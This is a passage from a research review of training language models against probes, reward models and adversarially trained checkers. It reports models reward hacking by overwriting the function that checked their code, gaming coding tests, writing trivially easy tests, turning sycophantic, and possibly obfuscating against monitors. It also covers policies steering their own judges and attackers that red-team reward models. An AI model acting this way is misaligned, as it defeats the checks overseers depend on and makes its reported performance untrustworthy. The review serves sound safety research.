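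The policy did learn to give up almost every true claim that the probe wrongly flagged, whereas the original Gemma maintained about 37% of them. This happened because the reward gave no credit for maintaining a claim, even a true one. At test time the system wrongly flags about one true claim per answer, and the policy then "corrects" or retracts it. Blocking the gradient does not prevent this kind of problem, which came from the reward even though the probes worked as intended.

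### Penalty or screening?

RLFR rewards a behavior that developers want. Researchers advised by Nanda tested whether probes could also suppress a behavior that RL was encouraging. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on difficult programming problems with a flaw in the test environment, which let the model's code overwrite the function that checked it. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of its responses. After 200 steps of ordinary RL, it reward hacked 79% of the time.

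The researchers compared two ways of using a monitor that flags reward hacking. The penalty lowers a flagged response's reward by the full amount a correct solution earns. Screening leaves flagged responses out of the update, so training neither encourages nor discourages them. They tried each method with a perfect monitor, versions of it with some verdicts deliberately reversed, a linear probe that no gradient passed through, and a language-model judge (Claude Haiku 4.5). They did three training runs for each combination.

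With the perfect monitor, the penalty kept reward hacking at about 0% and screening kept it to 0.9%. Screening's rate was slightly higher because some responses both overwrote the test function and solved the problem. The monitor didn't count these as reward hacking, so training kept reinforcing the overwriting. Both methods produced models that solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. When monitors made mistakes, screening left the model about 2 percentage points better at programming than the penalty did at the same monitor accuracy, because a false alarm discarded a good solution instead of penalizing it.

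The probe classified only about 80% of responses correctly during training, yet penalizing the responses it flagged eliminated reward hacking in all three runs. The monitor with 10% of its verdicts reversed was nominally more accurate, but one of its three penalty runs ended with a lot of reward hacking, and the three averaged 15%. The researchers suggested that the probe might detect early signs of reward hacking. The probe and the monitor also made different kinds of errors. Each run produced about 51,000 responses, and no run with the probe penalty contained more than three cases of reward hacking, so nearly all the probe's errors must have been false alarms, whereas the degraded monitor missed one hack in ten by design.

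Those misses mattered because of how the rewards were set. Most wrong answers earned 0.5 for correct formatting, and a hack that the monitor missed earned 3.5. With a penalty of 3, a hack that it caught still earned 0.5. Since the monitor missed 10% of hacks, a hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. Once hacking had become common enough for this average to hold, RL favored it over failing honestly. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have punished false alarms more heavily. A developer choosing a probe as a monitor should care more about how many hacks it misses than about its overall accuracy, and should set the penalty based on that miss rate.

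The language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks, and its penalty still gave some protection. With screening, two of the three runs using the judge and one of the three using the probe ended in reward hacking. In those three runs, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points from the start to the end of training, while in the others it changed little. Obfuscation would produce a drop like this, and the researchers thought it suggestive but had too few runs to be sure. Screening may also have made these failures worse, since each missed hack has more influence on the update when the monitor has removed most of the other responses.

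Nanda had suggested that training on internals to reduce reward hacking might damage the ability to detect deception more generally. He was much less worried about using probes to fix a model's coding style. This experiment measured only reward hacking and programming ability, so it does not resolve his concern.

### A probe that worked as a selector and failed as a reward

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used one kind of probe in several roles with Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers into an equation that reaches a target. After ordinary RL with a reward from a short program that checks answers exactly, a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning scored a correct attempt higher than an incorrect one about 98% of the time.

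| Use of the probe | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best of 16 finished attempts | 54.9% | 67.0% |
| Sole reward, starting from the RL-trained model | 55.0% | 23.6% |
| Sole reward, starting from the model before RL | 29.0% | 7.3% |
| Multiply the program's reward by the probe's score | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Choose which 4 of every 8 attempts to train on | 58.3% | 59.8% |

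Using the probe as a selector added 12.1 points without changing the model. When the probe was instead the sole reward, 100 steps of training from the RL-trained model raised the probe's average score from 0.45 to 0.99 but lowered accuracy during training from 57% to 32%. The drop on held-out problems, shown in the table, was even larger. Combining the probe with the exact check avoided this collapse, though the gains in the table's last two rows are too small to be reliable. Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the two scores, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, regardless of its probe score.

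They attribute the pattern to how much "gradient access" the policy had to the probe. But the failed reward was detached in the sense used here, because the probe read the activations of a reference copy. So blocking the direct gradient was not enough to make this probe a safe reward.

### What separates the successes from the failure

The experiments differ in whether the reward included an independent check of the answer. In the coding experiment, the tests supplied the reward and the probe could only reduce it. In the multiplied version of the Countdown reward, the exact check limited the reward for a wrong answer. RLFR had no such check on factual accuracy, because its other judges assessed only qualities such as legibility and specificity. An independent check seems to help a great deal, but RLFR succeeded without one.

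RLFR gave the policy an easy, honest way to raise its reward, which was to retract unsupported claims more often. Before training, Gemma chose to retract only 13% of these claims, but when it tried, it did so properly 69% of the time. A Countdown policy, by contrast, had to get better at arithmetic. This difference fits Nanda's condition that the intervention must be harder to get around than the desired behavior is to learn.

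The model could have learned to do better arithmetic. Starting from the same model, RL with the exact check raised accuracy from 29% to 55% in 100 steps, while RL with the probe's score lowered it to 7%. An honest way to raise the probe's score therefore has to be both available and easier to learn than any other way of raising it.

How easy that is depends partly on the examples used to train the probe. Prasad and colleagues trained their reward probes on about 630,000 graded repairs, including hundreds of thousands of failed ones, so the examples included many attempts that sounded reasonable but were wrong. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained their probe on solutions in which correctness tended to go with a certain writing style. The probe was good enough for choosing among attempts from the same model, but under RL the style stopped going with correctness, and the score followed the style. Yeung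 and Ramaswamy suggest training a probe on correct and incorrect solutions rewritten in the same style, but they didn't test this.

RLFR used the original Gemma as its reference copy throughout, so the same text always received the same score. Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded their reference copy from the latest policy each round, so changes in the policy could affect later scores. Their model was also about a twenty-fourth the size of Gemma, and their KL penalty had a twentieth of the weight of RLFR's. Because the projects differed in so many ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

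The failed Countdown run shows how a developer might notice the problem. For about 30 steps, the probe's score stayed close to the true accuracy, and then the two separated quickly. A developer watching only the probe's score would have seen steady improvement. Prasad and colleagues propose saving money by calling a verifier only when a probe is uncertain. That would have missed this failure, because by the end the probe rated wrong answers as almost certainly right. Verifying a small random sample of outputs throughout training would have caught it.

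## The case for freezing the reward model and the case for retraining it

In Goodfire's hallucination project, the probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model. Developers who use a reward model face a similar choice. They can train it once and freeze it, or keep retraining it on the policy's current outputs.

A frozen reward model gives the policy a fixed target. If the average score on the same prompts rises, the policy must have changed, because the reward model hasn't. Engineers can repeat a run with the same reward model, and they can rescore old outputs to find when a fault appeared. The policy also can't influence the reward model, which learns nothing from it. But the reward model was trained on outputs from an earlier policy, and RL moves the policy toward different outputs, on which nobody has checked the reward model's scores.

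### How far a policy can go against a frozen reward model

To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of an output, and human labels are too expensive to collect throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They treated its scores as the truth and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimized language models against the smaller ones, while tracking the score from the large one. Under RL, the true reward followed this formula:

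R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, and R is the true reward relative to the start. The constant α governs the early gains, and β governs how quickly they shrink as the policy moves toward outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. R peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the true reward peaks at about 3.1 near d = 10.3. By d = 28 the gain is gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising throughout.

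Larger reward models had a smaller β, and even a small reduction in β moves the peak much further out. Reducing β from 0.3 to 0.25 would move it from 10.3 to about 20. In these experiments, a KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier along the same curve, much as ending training sooner would have done, although Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their training settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion but peaked at almost the same distance.

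Gao and colleagues warned that the formula might fail for a policy that actively manipulates the reward model, which their models were too weak to do. That warning matters more for today's far more capable models. The paper's setup also leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want, because it treats the large reward model as correct by definition.

Later work has extended the formula to include the amount of training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods training a policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, also overoptimize, and that the same curve fits them.

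Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a policy should move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. They proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. K limits how selective the policy can be, and M limits how well good responses can be distinguished from bad ones. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization risks making the policy worse. When data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

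The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the ground truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 99% of the variation in the best gain for the smallest reward model, against 57% for a straight line. But a curve proportional to log M, without the square root, fitted that model's results almost as well, and the two curves differed only modestly in fit for the larger models.

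The experiments also selected the best of up to 8,192 responses or reweighted sampled responses, rather than training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL divergence than such selection, so developers can't take log M as the KL budget for an RL run. The theorem also assumes that whoever chooses the comparisons knows nothing yet about the rewards. Retraining breaks this assumption because it collects new comparisons where earlier optimization has moved the policy. The theorem therefore shows how slowly more data of the original kind will help, but it doesn't show how much these new comparisons would help.

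### Backpropagating through a frozen reward model in image generators

A reward model's gradient can reach an image generator directly because there are no sampled words to block it. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over a series of steps. Each step is a smooth calculation, so the gradient can run back through the finished image and into the generator's weights.

DRaFT (Clark et al., 2023) and AlignProp (Prabhudesai et al., 2023) both fine-tune image generators in this way. The reward models stay frozen and predict, for example, how attractive people would find an image. Both methods raised the reward models' scores with much less training than RL needed.

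Overoptimization made the generated images less varied. When Clark and colleagues trained for a high aesthetic score, the generator's images became increasingly alike. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that sending the gradient back through every denoising step could make the model produce the same image whatever the prompt. They reduced the problem by cutting the gradient off after a random number of steps. Clark and colleagues weakened the effect after training by scaling down the changes fine-tuning had made to the weights.

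A person can spot this failure by looking at a few images side by side, but the aesthetic reward model scores one image at a time, so a thousand copies of an attractive picture all score well. Freezing the reward model kept the target fixed but couldn't make it include variety.

### Retraining between rounds

The case for retraining is about as old as learning rewards from human comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues normally had people compare new clips of an agent's behavior throughout its training. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead, the agent sometimes learned strange behavior. In the video game Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies became very long.

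In iterated RLHF, developers train a policy, collect preferences on its new outputs, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. They assumed that k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance and that α and β stay the same, which adds β log k inside the brackets:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the same illustrative constants, four rounds compare with one as follows.

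| Distance d | True reward, one frozen reward model | True reward, four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 10.3 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 10.3 |
| 28 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| 40 | −4.3 | 12.4 |

The peak moves four times as far out and becomes four times as high, because each round in the calculation repeats the same curve from a new starting point. Gao and colleagues expected this to hold only up to some number of rounds.

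*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the idea over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model again supplied the true preferences. In the first round, the true reward became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 (a square-root distance of about 14). By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, provided that each round restarted the policy from the original model.

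Pooling the preference data from every round worked best. Reward models trained only on the latest round's data also avoided the collapse, though they had no more data than the first reward model. Training on preferences about an optimized policy's outputs therefore seems to help even without a larger dataset.

The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained whatever Wolf and colleagues tried. The starting point of each round also mattered a great deal. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. This weakens the estimate in the table, which assumes that each round continues from the last. But the estimate also assumes short rounds, and Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 training steps in each, enough for the policy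 to overoptimize before the reward model was retrained. A better reward model can't necessarily repair a policy that has already overoptimized, so developers who retrain should stop each round early or go back to an earlier model.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that retraining the reward model also failed to prevent hacking. The policies learned patterns that the reward model favored, and these came to appear in most responses. Retraining on the discovered patterns raised the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons only from 78.5% to 78.6%. The paper's own method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model and adds penalties that it updates as new patterns appear. This suppressed the patterns and produced better policies than the reward model alone. However, Dynalize can only penalize a pattern that has already appeared in the outputs,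 and a language model has to check every response for it.

Wolf and colleagues had a source of new labels that was correct by definition, which most developers lack. Human graders may share the reward model's blind spots, and their new comparisons would then reinforce those blind spots.

### Updating the judge while the policy trains

Co-training shortens the rounds until the judge changes every few steps. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cooper* for mathematics problems with known answers. Their reward model reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's response. At each step, it scores 16 responses per problem, and the policy learns from the scores. Then a simple program picks a response it can confirm as correct, another language model rewrites that response to end in a wrong answer, and the reward model is updated to score the correct one higher.

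The program suits this job because it is much better at finding good examples than at grading every response. In a test, 96% of the responses it accepted were correct, but it recognized only 63% of the correct responses because it can't read answers in unfamiliar formats.

Training with a frozen reward model collapsed after about 120 steps, when the reward rose sharply toward its maximum while accuracy on a standard mathematics test dropped from 58% to below 52%. A small Llama model's average accuracy across five tests fell from 38.5% to 24.8% after training with the frozen reward model, but rose to 42.7% with the co-trained one.

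Hong and colleagues also trained the Llama model with the simple program as the reward and no reward model, and it reached 42.2%. The program's reward avoided the collapse seen with the frozen reward model, and co-training scored half a percentage point higher. Co-training would be more valuable for tasks that no program can grade, but those tasks would lack the program it uses to pick out correct examples.

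The reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark was 89.4% before RL began and stayed near 89.7% throughout co-training. The policy exploited one version but not the other, even though their benchmark scores were nearly the same. This result and the tiny change in accuracy in the Dynalize experiments suggest that a fixed test set is a poor guide to how a reward model will hold up under optimization.

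*RL Tango* (2025) goes further and trains both the policy and the judge with RL. The judge, which the paper calls a verifier, is a language model that writes a verdict on each step of a solution and then on the whole. The verifier is rewarded when its overall verdict agrees with the known answer, and the policy is rewarded for a correct answer and for steps that the verifier approves. Training alternates between the two, with three policy updates for every verifier update. After 200 policy updates, the policy averaged 46.1% on five sets of competition problems, compared with 37.0% for ordinary RL on the answers alone.

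Most of the policy's early solutions were incorrect, so the verifier learned to label every solution incorrect. The researchers fixed this by giving the rarer correct solutions more weight. They also reduced the weight of the verifier's step rewards during training, from 10% to 0.1% in the main version, partly to limit reward hacking. By the end, nearly all of the policy's reward came from the known answers.

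In a smaller experiment, a policy trained with a frozen verifier ended up worse than one trained without a verifier. However, that verifier's feedback on individual steps was inaccurate from the beginning, so the result shows that a bad verifier can do harm but isn't evidence for or against freezing a good one.

Both projects had reference answers that neither the policy nor the judge could change. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that updating the judge keeps it familiar with the policy's current outputs, but the two may also settle into a new form of hacking that the judge doesn't detect. If the judge learns only from its own earlier verdicts, it has no such reference answers to correct it.

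### Rewarding the policy for steering its judge

When a judge learns from the policy's outputs, the policy can influence the judge. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. The child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and so asks the mother.

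Now suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career the child pursues. Asking her still yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1. The child therefore asks her and accepts the penalty, even though it is a loss by the standards of both careers. The child no longer learns anything by asking, because the choice of parent determines the answer.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Their stricter standard is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but can't alter. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either one only reveals a fact.

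A process can be unriggable and still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% whatever it chooses, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

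In their simulations, an agent sometimes avoided learning which career the parents preferred. When both would have said "doctor", it didn't ask them, and it pursued the banker's money while the question remained unsettled. A policy trained alongside its judge could have a similar incentive to avoid producing examples that would teach the judge to give it lower rewards.

Armstrong and colleagues propose using the reward function that the agent would have learned if it had followed some fixed default behavior. They think any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A reward model frozen before training begins meets the stricter standard because nothing the policy does can alter it.

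Whether a policy learns to exploit this depends on what training gives it credit for. Suppose the coding agent can submit one of two patches. The reward model gives the honest patch 0.6 and the other patch 0.5, but if the other patch enters the reward model's training data, the reward model will score each of the agent's next ten patches 0.05 higher. The honest patch earns more reward if training credits each patch only with its own score. If training also credits a patch with the later increases it causes, the other patch earns 0.5 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the honest one.

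Co-training therefore needs another stop besides the one that keeps the direct gradient out of the policy. Developers should score each output with a version of the judge that has not yet been trained on it, and they should stop both later rewards and gradients from flowing back through the judge's update. Cooper already scores responses before it updates the reward model.

This removes the reward for steering the judge, but outputs can still influence it. If an output happens to make the judge score similar outputs higher, the next round will reinforce them. The policy and the judge then drift together, even though the first output was never rewarded for its effect on the judge. Only labels from outside the loop can correct that drift.

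### Limiting credit across time steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar limit within a single task. Ordinary RL credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to spend an early step making a later evaluation easier. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, credits each action only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive that ordinary RL creates to control later states or rewards.

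They tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on programming problems where the model wrote its own tests and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, but not for writing thorough ones. Under ordinary RL, it learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the held-back tests. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back the credit went. The researchers had first prompted the model to program badly, to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected what it learned.

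The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. In another task, the model had to assess loan applications without considering nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision, nationality influenced the decisions again. A frozen model doesn't learn, but its outputs still depend on what the policy gives it, and training can reward the policy for exploiting that dependence.

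MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as special-casing tests that already exist. It also leaves the agent with an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. And it may reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, and advised better monitoring instead. They didn't test MONA with a judge that keeps learning. To apply it to such a judge, developers would have to treat each update of the judge as a later step and give earlier outputs no credit for it.

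### Refreshing a probe

The dispute changes somewhat when the judge is a probe. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda is more worried about retraining a probe every 100 steps than about training against a frozen one. He expects that researchers could probably fit a new probe to a model that was trained against a frozen one. He thinks repeated retraining would likely produce models whose representations no probe can easily read, which might break other interpretability techniques too. He admits that retraining the probe would probably make the model's training more effective, so developers will be tempted to do it.

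A commenter was not convinced and described three possible outcomes. The model may improve as intended without changing how it represents the concept. It may change its representation in a way a refreshed probe can still follow. Or it may change its representation so much that refreshing no longer helps. The commenter argued that reaching the second outcome once doesn't make the third more likely. A model that has shifted in a way a linear probe can follow may well do so again, so a developer who thought the risk worth taking at the start has no reason to stop after one refresh. Nanda replied that repeated refreshing puts much more pressure on the model's probeability and will eventually destroy it.

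Both could be right, because the commenter was considering the next refresh and Nanda was considering the whole series. Suppose each refresh carries a 2% risk that the concept becomes unreadable. A developer might reasonably accept that risk each time. But a run of 5,000 steps with a refresh every 100 steps has 50 refreshes, so the chance of losing the concept at some point is 64%. The true risk per refresh could be far smaller or larger, and it might change during the run.

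The effect of retraining a probe also depends on which model's activations it reads. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, retraining it changes only which texts score well, much as retraining a reward model would. Nanda's concern applies to probes that read the policy itself. It is strongest when the direct gradient is kept, because training can then act on each new direction that a retrained probe finds. The commenter proposed keeping the direct gradient and constantly retraining the probe, hoping that the retraining would make the gradient safe to keep.

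Neither of them cited an experiment, and Nanda said he didn't know what effect training against even a frozen probe would have. Goodfire's result fits his guess about frozen probes, since its monitoring probes caught almost as many of the trained model's hallucinations as of the original's. But those probes read a frozen copy of the model during training, so training put no direct pressure on the policy's own representations. Cooper's reward model stayed accurate through constant updates, but it reads text and learned from answers that a program had confirmed. To settle the question, researchers would have to train identical policies against probes that read the policy's own activations, keeping the probes frozen for one policy and retraining them for the other. They would then have to use independent labels to test how well new probes work on each policy.

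## The case for training the checker against an adversary

Retraining a reward model on the policy's outputs corrects its errors only after the policy has started to exploit them. Some researchers think that if a policy will be optimized against a checker, developers should first optimize against it in a controlled setting, where they can find outputs that score too high and train the checker to score them correctly. Researchers call this adversarial training. The policy can search for the checker's errors itself as it trains, or developers can train a separate attacker to find them, then repair the checker and discard the attacker.

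### When the policy is the adversary

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, use the first arrangement. A generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that each one came from the training data rather than the generator. The discriminator learns to tell the two apart while the generator learns to fool it. An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator's gradient, but a text or music generator has to be trained with RL.

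Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. When they rewarded only harmony, its playing became repetitive. They added a discriminator, and each round of training then went as follows:

1. The policy plays chords to a batch of melodies without hearing what comes next.
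2. Other reward models score how well the chords fit, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that the chords came from a dataset of composed music. The policy earns an extra reward of −log(1 − D).
3. RL updates the policy.
4. The discriminator trains on the policy's new chords and on chords from the dataset, but only if the extra reward has recently averaged more than 1.

An extra reward of 1 corresponds to a discriminator score, D, of about 0.63, so the discriminator learns only when the policy is fooling it fairly well. If it learned too quickly, it would give everything the policy played a very low score, and the policy would have little to learn from. In simulations and in sessions with 12 expert musicians, the resulting model played more varied chords that also fit the melody better.

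A discriminator of this kind measures whether an output resembles its examples, which may differ from whether the output is good. It also becomes less informative as training succeeds. Suppose an output has probability p in the data and q under the policy, and the discriminator is trained on equal amounts of both. Its best estimate of the probability that the output came from the data is p/(p + q), which is one half for every output once the policy matches the data. This is the goal of a GAN, but a deception checker that gave every output the same score would be useless for inspecting the finished model.

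Language-model researchers have returned to the idea in the past year or so. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the co-trained judge supplies the only reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) keeps a separate check on correctness and uses the discriminator to keep the policy close to human demonstrations. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) also keeps the answer check, and reports gains of 7.3 and 10 points on a mathematics competition for two small models. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic names a requirement that the policy's output probably fails, and an external validator checks whether it does. The critic and the policy both learn from the result, so the critic gains nothing by inventing faults.

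### An attacker that developers throw away

In the other arrangement, the policy meets only the repaired checker. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, developed a version called Adv-RM. Their attacker has to find bad responses that score well, but nobody has labeled its responses as good or bad. Adv-RM gets around this by using a second reward model, on the theory that when two similar reward models disagree strongly about a response, the response is probably unusual and poor. In their controlled experiments, a round went like this:

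1. Developers train two reward models, A and B, on the same preferences in a different order. A larger reward model supplies these preferences in place of people, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.
2. They copy the starting policy and use RL to train the copy to write responses that A scores above average and B scores very low.
3. They keep the responses on which A and B disagree far more than usual.
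4. They pair about 1,000 of these with good ordinary responses to the same prompts, label the ordinary responses as better, and add the pairs to the original data.
5. They train a new reward model from scratch.

After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. The policy then trained on the repaired reward model's score in the usual way, without the attacker.

Bukharin and colleagues chose not to penalize the policy whenever the reward models disagreed, because disagreement helps to find serious errors but would mostly add noise to the policy's reward. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary responses (−0.05), compared with −0.70 on the attacker's responses.

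For all 128 test prompts, the attacker found responses that A rated above average and the larger reward model rated among the worst. An ordinary policy, even when trained for three times the optimal time, produced such a response on only about 1% of the prompts. The attacker may therefore be finding errors that the policy would never have exploited, which raises a doubt about the method.

Results from training policies largely resolve that doubt. With real human preference data, policies trained on the repaired reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. Adv-RM also gave more stable training than averaging several reward models, subtracting their disagreement from the average, or teaching the reward model to reject responses taken from other prompts. The last method was a strong competitor, and developers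 could combine it with Adv-RM.

In the controlled experiments, the best policy trained with Adv-RM was only slightly better than the best policy trained without it, so a developer who knew exactly when to stop training would gain little. The method mainly helps developers who can't tell when reward hacking has begun, which is the usual situation. It also uses three times as much computing, 672 GPU-hours against 224, because each round of attack and repair takes about as much as an ordinary RLHF run.

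### Repairing the reward model or adding an auditor

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model frozen and trains a second checker beside it. This checker, the auditor, is a small classifier that takes the reward model's activations as input. An attacker, called the hacker, learns to earn high rewards without being detected by the auditor, while the auditor learns to recognize the hacker's responses. Developers then discard the hacker and freeze the auditor. When they train the policy, they multiply each reward by a power of the auditor's confidence that the response is genuine.

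Among responses with similarly high rewards, the auditor gave genuine ones an average confidence of 0.89 and exploitative ones 0.21. Squaring those numbers gives 0.79 and 0.04, so a typical genuine response keeps most of its reward and a typical exploit loses nearly all of it.

The paper compared several methods on three models. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

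| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming of coding tests | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Frozen reward model with auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The last two methods used the same hacker, so the auditor helped more than retraining the reward model on what the hacker found. Beigi and colleagues say this is because retraining is a one-time fix, whereas the auditor acts throughout training. That explanation is unconvincing, because the auditor and the retrained reward model are both frozen while the policy trains, and both score every response. The auditor's advantage may come from being a separate classifier with one job. Even with the auditor, the policy gamed the coding tests almost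 five times as often as it did before RL.

Researchers have also trained attackers against process reward models, which grade each step of a solution. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a generator to alter correct steps in mathematics solutions. The generator earned 1 point for a wrong step that the reward model accepted, 0 for a wrong step that it rejected, and −1 for a step that was still correct. A program determined which steps were correct by comparing them with a reference solution. A separate policy, Gemma-3-12B, solved 86.8% of a set of test problems after training with this reward model. It solved 80.0% after training on final answers alone and 83.0% after training with the best competing process reward model.

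### Prover–verifier games and latent adversarial training

An earlier OpenAI project, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), trained a checker using deliberately deceptive solutions. The goal was to produce solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model, and ultimately a person, could check. A single large model, the prover, earned reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that did so. Each round trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, using the known answers as labels, and then trained a new prover against it.

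Verifiers from later rounds were harder to fool, and new provers trained only for the sneaky role needed more steps to succeed against them. People given 45 seconds per solution got better at judging the helpful prover's work. But the helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid the legibility tax by training a solver for correctness, freezing it, and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier can check them. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for a prover trained in roughly the original way. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

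Latent adversarial training needs no attacking model at all. It searches for a small change to a network's activations that makes the network misbehave, and then trains the network to behave well despite the change. If f computes the activations for an input x, g turns them into an output, and y is the desired output, training solves

min over weights θ of [ max over changes δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of loss( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

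The limit ε keeps δ, the change to the activations, small. Training uses one gradient to adjust δ to increase the loss and another to adjust the weights to reduce it, then discards δ. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) proposed the method for failures that developers can't foresee, since a change in activations can stand in for an input nobody has thought of. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) aimed the changes at particular harmful outputs.

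Later results were mixed. Abbas and Petrova (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that the method made a model's refusals harder to disable with information from other models but easier with information from the model itself. These projects trained the model that answers users, but *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) developed a more efficient version and tested it on language-model classifiers, which are much closer to the checkers discussed here.

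### Errors the attacker doesn't find

Adversarial training can repair only the errors that the attacker finds. Adv-RM rewards its attacker for finding responses on which two reward models disagree, so the attacker gets no reward for a bad response that both models score highly. If human graders tend to prefer confident answers, for example, both reward models will learn to score them highly too. Juneja and colleagues found that their reward model still accepted solutions that used a theorem where it didn't apply, and they suspect that the generator rarely produced such mistakes.

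An attacker's attacks can also become less varied as it becomes more successful. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker against a chat model over 12 rounds. Its success rate in training rose from about 4% to 40%, while the variety of its attacks fell by more than a third in all three runs. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 of their attacker's responses made the final policy worse, and they suspect the responses were too similar. OpenAI's Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained their attacker against many models at once to keep it from specializing. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that training a reward model against one kind of manipulation often gave little protection against others. Training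 against several kinds together worked better and reduced reward hacking in the policy.

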